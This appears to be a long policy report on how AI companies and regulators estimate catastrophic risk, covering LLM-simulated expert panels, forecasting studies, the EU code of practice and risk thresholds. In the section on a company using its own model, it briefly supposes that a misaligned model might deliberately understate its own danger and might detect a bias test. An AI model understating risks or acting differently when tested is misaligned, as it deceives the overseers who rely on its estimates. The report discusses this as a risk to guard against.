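The estimates had small errors as well as a high correlation with the actual scores. In the later version, the average errors on Cybench were 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1. The correlation alone doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a panel that doubled every score would have a perfect correlation. The models were also not just reciting scores from their training data, since their errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points when they had to recall the Cybench scores without seeing the other scores.

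The panels therefore passed both tests, but the tests were much easier than the real task. A panel could estimate a system's missing score from the known scores of a weaker system and a stronger one, since the missing score probably lay between them. No list of known results exists for ransomware attacks with future AI.

Lorenz and Fritz also had the panels repeat SaferAI's pilot, in which two small groups of human experts estimated the chance that criminals successfully make and install malicious software. The two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the group with the higher estimates by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1 differed from it by 12.8 points.

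GPT-5.1 was closer to one human group than the two groups were to each other, as Lorenz and Fritz emphasise, but it was at least 11.6 points from the other group. The human groups are a poor standard of comparison, since they had only three and two members left by the harder puzzles. On one puzzle the models gave 51% to 61% and the humans 30% to 39%, although Lorenz and Fritz write that the models stayed within the range of human judgements.

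The descriptions of the experts made little difference to the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five with the same description of a superforecaster, the average estimates changed by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. A company that wants a variety of opinions would probably do better to use several models.

### When the whole panel shares a mistake

For the later version, Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels the ransomware questions that SaferAI's nine human experts had answered. The table shows each panel's median second-round answers for AI that can solve the hardest of the chosen tasks. The last row is the product of the two medians.

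| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Opus 4.1's total is 13 times the human experts' figure and 19 times GPT-5.1's. SaferAI had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower quantities than the human experts, but Opus 4.1, also an Anthropic model, gave much higher ones. So a company can't correct simulated experts' estimates by assuming they are always too low or always too high.

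The panels' reasons did not explain the gap. Both panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but reached very different numbers. This is a serious problem for a Delphi exercise, in which experts are supposed to settle their differences by comparing reasons.

In another case, Lorenz and Fritz did find the cause. The question sheet gave 30% as the share of victims who pay a ransom and $550,000 as the average amount they pay. It was unclear whether the question about the average ransom covered all victims or only those who pay. The human experts took it to mean only those who pay, as SaferAI had intended. In each simulated panel, four of the five experts instead started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

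The second round made the Opus 4.1 panel's estimates worse. The one expert that had read the question as intended cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' much lower figures, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the expert in the same position kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

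The simulated experts seem to pay a lot of attention to the rest of the panel. They mentioned the panel's average or its feedback in about half of their explanations, while the human experts did so in 0.6% of theirs. Since the simulated experts received feedback only before the second round, they must have mentioned it in nearly every second-round answer. The human experts discussed their estimates in a meeting instead of reading a summary, which may explain some of the difference.

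When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Repeating the whole study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. A company could use simulated experts to find and fix unclear questions cheaply before human experts see them.

Simulated panels can also take account of new evidence quickly. In a similar exercise on melting ice sheets, Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after the original human study. GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise then fell by about 20%, though Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that this was the right amount.

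They suggest that human experts estimate the most important quantities and models estimate the rest. In the ransomware scenario, the experts would estimate the numbers of groups and attempts, because the total depends heavily on both and the models' estimates of them differ most.

### Forecasting contests and rare harms

AI systems have recently become very good at predicting events whose outcomes can be checked. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), no AI had won it before.

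Lorenz and Fritz cite an earlier study, *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts of several language models and those of a group of human forecasters. Murray and colleagues expect models to forecast better as their general abilities improve. They add that models only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because models are much faster and cheaper.

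Some parts of a risk model resemble questions in forecasting contests because their answers can be checked later, such as how many ransomware groups are active next year or what share of known victims pay. A company could test its simulated experts on a few dozen such questions before trusting their baselines. Estimates of uplift concern hypothetical AI models, and Lorenz and Fritz point out that questions about hypotheticals rarely get an answer, so a company can't simply wait and score these estimates.

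Forecasting contests provide even less evidence about how well AI systems estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. A system that badly underestimates these risks will look accurate until a disaster happens, as would a Delphi panel. Contests also have few questions about events this unlikely, so a system can win by doing well on the others.

A language model also has no special source of information about disasters that have never happened. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for estimating catastrophic risk from AI, and that experts often have to guess. Models learn partly from what those experts have written, so their agreement with the experts adds little evidence. Lohn recommends that policymakers also describe uncertainty in ways that do not require a probability.

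### Using a company's own model

A company may want its own model to estimate the risk of a release, because a model on the company's own servers can safely use secret test results that outside experts could leak. But the company would then be relying on its own product to judge whether a product is safe to sell.

SaferAI's study had a mild version of this problem. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to help define what the AI of late 2025 could do, then had the same model estimate how much damage such AI would cause. Sonnet 4.5's estimates were lower than the human experts', but this is not good evidence of bias, since Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones.

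Bias could still arise in training. A company that trains its model to describe the company's products favourably might also unintentionally lower the model's estimates of their risks. A model that pursues aims its developers did not intend might deliberately understate the danger, and the company most needs an accurate estimate in that case.

The company can also rerun the panel until it gets a result it likes. At $11 and 11 minutes per run, it could run the panel 20 times in an afternoon with different models, wordings and expert descriptions, and managers may see only the lowest total. Doing this with human experts would take months, and the experts would probably notice. To prevent this, the company could choose the model, the questions and the method of combining answers in advance, and have an outside evaluator run the panel.

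The evaluator could also test for favouritism by giving the model the same evidence twice, once under the company's name and once under a competitor's, in separate conversations so that the first answer can't influence the second. A consistent difference between the answers would suggest bias, although a capable model might detect the test.

Using someone else's model may be easier. Sending secret results to a competitor's servers would be risky, but a company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Lorenz and Fritz found that two such models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, estimated the missing test scores about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did. Both open-weight models came out after the three tests, so their training data may have included some of the scores.

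## Expert panels on epidemics and other AI risks

A company that doubts simulated experts, and has no time to convene human ones, could use existing estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts about epidemics and other disasters involving AI. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland have led a larger panel on 24 kinds of AI risk. Neither panel considered a particular company's release, so a company has to work out how the estimates apply to its own model.

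### The 2025 epidemic study

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

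| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| By early 2026, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would protect their most capable models against jailbreaks and not let the public download them, and major economies would require firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove an estimated 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points of risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario, or about 90%. An AI company controls only some of these measures, and the estimate doesn't show how much those would reduce the risk by themselves.

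Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute collected the forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. OpenAI's model o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within about two months of the last forecasts and more than five years earlier than most participants expected.

This error affects the baseline most, because an estimate without conditions averages over all the futures an expert considers possible. Suppose an expert gave a 10% chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and a 1.5% risk of an epidemic if it did. A baseline of 0.3% then implies a risk of about 0.17% if it didn't:

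0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% = 0.3%

This expert estimated the risk at 1.5% once AI has matched the virologists, five times the 0.3% baseline. A company that quoted the baseline after April 2025 would have been using a number that was already out of date, given the experts' other answers.

The error also casts some doubt on the 1.5%. People who expect that AI won't pass a test for five years probably think only a very capable system could pass it. They may have imagined a system much better than o3 at helping with real laboratory work. They may also have taken an early pass as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought, which would raise the risk for reasons that have little to do with virology.

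### Checking forecasts against a laboratory trial

In a later trial of how much AI helps with laboratory work, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many people in each group would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the results.

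| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help. The results correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But if the forecasters' 27% had been right, about 20 people with AI would have succeeded.

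The superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. Jackson and colleagues report that participants at a workshop on AI risk had doubted whether forecasting skill would carry over to such technical questions. It seems to have carried over here, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The forecasters had also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, including accidents, in 2028. After learning the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

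In the two studies, forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors make sense if test scores improve faster than practical usefulness. In that case, the 1.5% estimate was probably too high for the models of 2025, because the experts had inferred too much from the test. The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

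### The institute's 2026 forecasts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about larger dangers from AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
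|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

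A smaller disaster seemed much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031.

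Some of the forecasts will be easy to check soon. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. A company could use the experts' scores on such questions to decide whose reasons to read first, although an error wouldn't show that the experts were wrong about catastrophes.

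Another question shows how much the exact wording matters. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

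### The 272-expert Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Nearly half worked at universities and only nine at leading AI companies. They rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

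For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts divided the points once assuming that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

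| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new measures, it was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

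The experts disagreed widely, which these averages don't show. The study's 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, and individual answers varied much more. If all 120 experts on that risk answered, an interval of this width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. A panel in which four-fifths of the experts said 8% and the rest said 75% would have about the same average and spread. The researchers also report that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

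The choice between a mean and a median therefore matters a lot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites another survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Delphi study reports means for its probabilities of catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians.

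The study doesn't report how far the probabilities moved between rounds, though the researchers have published their data. Some experts changed their minds on other questions. One moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems after reading other people's comments. But the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, and there were hundreds of ratings to review, so stable answers might show only that busy experts left them alone.

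The experts may also have read the question differently. According to MIT FutureTech, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years, which leaves it unclear whether $100 billion in harm had to come from one event or could build up gradually. One expert on discrimination justified a rating by adding up harm from many small decisions. If experts on cybercrime did the same, their total could easily reach $100 billion. Even under the slow scenario in the institute's 2026 survey, losses reported to the FBI would total about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030, assuming steady growth between the forecast years.

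This might explain part of the difference between the two panels. The institute's experts implied a chance of about 16% by 2031 for any AI-driven event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. The Delphi researchers also suggest that their experts may be unusually worried, because they volunteered for a survey about AI risk and rated only their own subjects.

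The estimates can't be added together either, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a weapon could count under both of the first two rows in the table. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

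### From a broad category to one model

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk that release would add. The Delphi study's 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks covers every developer, every government and five years of progress. Dividing it by the number of models wouldn't give the risk added by one release, because that depends on what is already available. A model that can help an amateur plan a serious attack might add a lot of risk if it is the first to do so, but almost none if it is the tenth.

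The estimates also lack a baseline without AI. Vasco Grilo asked how the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, in a comment on a post by Slattery, one of the study's researchers (*Prioritizing Risks from AI*, 2026). If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 21% with AI and would have been 18% without it, even stopping all AI development would lower it by only three percentage points.

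A company could still use the study as a checklist to see whether it has overlooked any of the 24 risks. The ranking is less useful, because the average severity scores of the top five range only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. A company can't use the estimates that assume pragmatic measures to choose safeguards, since the researchers deliberately left the measures vague and different experts may have imagined different ones.

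Forecasts tied to a measurable result are easier to apply. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that Active Site repeated its trial with newer models. The median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of the participants with AI completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A company could run the same trial with its unreleased model. If 15% succeeded, a straight line between the first two estimates would give an estimate of about 0.5%.

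This is still a forecast for a world that contains such models, whoever releases them. To estimate how much its own release would add to the risk, the company would also have to estimate the risk if it held its model back and competitors released theirs. But it would at least start from evidence about its own product and from forecasts made before anyone knew which company might benefit from them.

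### Uncertainty without a single probability

In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn argues that a single probability does not separate randomness from ignorance. People can't predict how a fair die will land, but they know what is on its sides. With AI catastrophes, they mostly don't know what is on the sides.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn describes three ways to answer a question about rolling a star:

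- **Belief** measures the evidence in favour. You know of one star among six sides, so it is 1/6, or about 17%.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after you remove the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6, or about 67%.
- **Probability** could be 1/3, or about 33%, if you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides you haven't seen. If you turn the die over and see them, all three numbers become equal.

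Two experts assessing a model release could both give a 10% probability of a disaster but base it on very different amounts of evidence. In the example below, each expert divides a total of 1 between evidence for a disaster, evidence against it and ignorance. In Lohn's scheme, the probability is the evidence for a disaster divided by the sum of the evidence for and against it.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
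|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% | 1% | 91% |

Experts A and B both give an estimate of 10%. Expert A thinks more testing would be pointless because the company already knows everything relevant, while Expert B thinks the company knows so little that another month of tests could completely change the answer. A manager who heard only the two estimates would miss Expert B's reasoning, which is the best argument for a delay.

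Lohn recommends that policymakers ask two questions in addition to asking for probabilities: how strong is the evidence that the event will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? A company could easily add both to a Delphi questionnaire.

The calculations are harder to defend. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because there is a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance that neither has good evidence. If the remainders represent evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice with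 them than with probabilities.

They also leave the decision open. Expert B's Belief is well below a company limit of 5%, and Expert B's Plausibility is far above it. A company that used Belief could approve almost any new kind of model, since there would be little evidence of harm yet, while one that used Plausibility could approve almost none.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whom Lohn cites, argued in July 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They have a good case. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have no past events to count, as insurers do with house fires, and no tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers do with asteroids. Superforecasters have shown good judgement about elections and wars, but this is weak evidence that they can tell a 0.1% risk of extinction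 from a 5% one. The evidence that Delphi panels work comes mostly from short-term questions with known answers.

Ten years without a human-caused epidemic would barely help anyone decide whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, even though the second estimate is five times the first. The chance of ten such years is 97% if the risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Experts disagree so much that someone who wants a particular answer can usually find an estimate to support it. Among the 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0% to 70%. Lohn mentions a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and a "skeptical" group put it at 0.1%. A company could cite the skeptical group to justify a launch and its critics could cite the concerned group to oppose it, but the estimates would make both arguments sound more scientific than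 they are.

Even so, a company can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is. Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth $2 billion, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If managers weigh both fairly and release the model, they are acting as if the release adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If they hold it back because of the danger, they are acting as if it adds more. Other people will find this judgement harder to question if the managers refuse to write down a probability.

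This reply doesn't show that a panel's estimate is better than the managers' own. It is also weaker when applied to government policy, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's original target. A company can hold back its own product on much weaker evidence than a government needs to restrict other people's work, because the government owes those people a justification they can examine.

An unreliable estimate can be good enough for some decisions. In the epidemic study, safeguards cut the median expert's estimate of the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year. Safeguards that cost $100 million a year would then be worthwhile unless the experts exaggerated the reduction more than 85-fold.

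Some forecasters' estimates would leave little of that margin. In the survey before the laboratory trial, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, at most a sixtieth of the median. If their estimates of the safeguards' effect were also 60 times lower, the safeguards would still be worth about $140 million a year, slightly more than they cost. If the safeguards cost $1 billion, the median expert would still favour them, but these forecasters would not. The company would then have a good reason to pay for better evidence, such as a trial with its own model, before relying on either group.

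## The European code of practice: required risk estimates and acceptance levels

A company that has estimated the risk from a release still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires developers of the most advanced models to assess those models' risks. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives more detail on how to do this.

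The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years.

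### What signatories do before a release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. The process resembles ISO's sequence of identification, analysis and evaluation:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
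2. Write scenarios that show how each risk could lead to harm.
3. Gather information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from past incidents or expert panels.
4. Test the model, including open-ended tests for abilities nobody expected.
5. Model each risk by tracing the pathways from the model to the harm (Measure 3.3).
6. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).
7. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1).

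If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before it proceeds. It may also have to restrict or withdraw the model.

Signatories must complete the full process before they put a model on the market. Until then, they can rely on lighter tests at points they choose, unless the results show that a more thorough assessment is needed. A company's own staff could therefore use a model for months before anyone fully assesses it.

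The company must justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company doesn't need the AI Office to approve the report before the launch. If the company is acting in good faith, the AI Office can let it launch with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later.

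Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model the company has already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on who should count as qualified and independent.

These evaluators only have to test the model. A company can trace the pathways, choose the probabilities and judge the result without consulting anyone outside it. Expert panels are one of eight suggested sources of information. Signatories must state whether outside bodies such as governments influence their decision to proceed, but they may answer that none do.

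Signatories do have to make one kind of forecast. For each risk with capability tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can use surveys and forecasts produced jointly with other companies. A Delphi panel would suit this question because the answer usually becomes known within a few years.

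### Estimates in words or numbers

Signatories must estimate probability and severity, but they don't have to put a number on either. The code gives three examples of acceptable formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| A score in words | "Moderate" or "critical" |
| A matrix in words | Probability "unlikely", impact "high" |
| A matrix in numbers | A range of percentages and a range of damage in euros |

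Probability distributions, like those from SaferAI's ransomware study, are also acceptable.

Suppose one company rates the risk of cyberattacks as "moderate", while another estimates a 1% to 5% chance that they will cause between €100 million and €1 billion in damage. The second estimate implies an expected loss of between €1 million (1% of €100 million) and €50 million (5% of €1 billion). That range is very wide, but the AI Office could compare it with a limit or with last year's estimate. It couldn't make either comparison with "moderate" unless the company had defined the word.

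According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and their results are difficult to compare because they use different methods, baselines and formats.

### "State of the art" without an agreed method

Signatories must use risk modelling and estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what the companies that build these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks.

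These definitions don't help much with risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is or what best practice should involve, and the code doesn't name a method. A company can't tell whether it has gone beyond best practice if its competitors haven't agreed on what that is.

In practice, the requirement probably means that a company must be able to defend its choice of method. Signatories must keep a record of why they chose a method they rely on as state of the art, and show it to the AI Office on request. This duty still applies when they report their estimates in words. If three managers agree on "moderate" after an hour's discussion, the format is acceptable, but the AI Office could reasonably ask why they didn't consult experts or trace the steps of an attack, as published studies have done.

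### Who has signed, and what happens to those who haven't

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

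Companies that refuse to sign the code must still follow the law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way, and GovAI notes that the Commission also draws on the code when judging the alternatives. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

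The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

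The AI Office seems to have begun with the mildest of its powers, requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests came a few weeks after security incidents at several large AI laboratories, and that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

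It is doubtful whether the AI Office has enough staff to examine the answers closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 in the safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

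### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on the most capable models that mostly requires large developers to disclose what they do. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and which capability thresholds they use. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

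The law defines catastrophic risk more precisely than the European code defines systemic risk. The definition covers certain single incidents, such as an attack with a biological weapon, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. But it only requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and gives no probability. Developers don't have to estimate one, and the law sets no acceptable level of risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the European maximum.

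A developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can also break the law. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but perhaps also a reason to prefer vague words, because it is much easier to show that "0.1%" was misleading than that "low" was.

### What to compare an estimate with

Signatories to the European code must set acceptance criteria, but these don't have to include a limit on risk. For the four risks that every company must assess, a company must define tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates to them. It could therefore estimate the probability of a catastrophe and report it to the AI Office without comparing it with any limit, as long as it justified its tiers in some other way.

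Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more direct approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a company might decide that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Such a limit applies to the harm itself, but risk estimates are much less reliable than capability tests. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

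In an example with invented numbers, a company decides that releasing a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs over $1 billion. Experts expect five serious attempts a year and estimate how often one would succeed with help from different models. They measure a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks the model can reliably complete.

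| Hardest tasks the model can complete | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of a major attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.5% | None |
| One hour | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.05 points |
| One day | 0.12% | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| One week | 0.20% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |

A model that can complete one-day tasks just meets the limit, so the company sets its capability threshold there. It can then test each new model on such tasks without asking the experts again. If it halves the limit to leave a safety margin, the threshold drops to one-hour tasks.

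The table also shows how good the safeguards need to be. A model that can complete one-week tasks adds 0.5 points, so safeguards would have to prevent at least 80% of that increase to bring it down to 0.1. Without a risk threshold, a company has no obvious way to judge whether safeguards that stop 60% of misuse are enough.

However, a limit on the increase from each release does not limit the total risk, so somebody also has to track the total. If ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points, and the increases add up, the risk triples from 0.5% to 1.5% even though every company has stayed within its limit.

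### One failure per billion flight hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

The number came from accident records. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on the rule, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided the allowance equally among them:

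1 / 10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

This works because flight hours measure exposure well. Airlines count them, an aircraft that flies twice as many has roughly twice as many chances to fail, and an hour on one airliner is much like an hour on another. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 330 years to reach a billion hours.

AI companies have no comparable unit. A limit of one catastrophe per billion answers would allow one a day for a model that gives a billion answers a day. Counting hours of use wouldn't be much better, because one skilled terrorist might add far more to the risk of a biological attack than millions of people asking for recipes. Counting models is also unsuitable, since some have far more users than others. Companies also can't count the use of a model that somebody has stolen or downloaded.

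The harm from one failure also varies much more. A crash can kill the people on board and some on the ground, but an AI-assisted attack could kill nobody or a million people. A company can avoid the exposure problem by setting yearly limits for all uses of a model combined, as in the cyberattack example. But it then has to estimate how many people will use the model and for what, and it has no long accident record from which to derive the limit.

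Airliner designers must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. As an example of a safety goal, Ziosi and colleagues give the similar rule that no single failure shall cause loss of life. An AI company could adopt such a rule for its safeguards without choosing a unit of exposure or estimating any probabilities. It would still have to check that no single trick could defeat two safeguards at once.

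### Who should set the level

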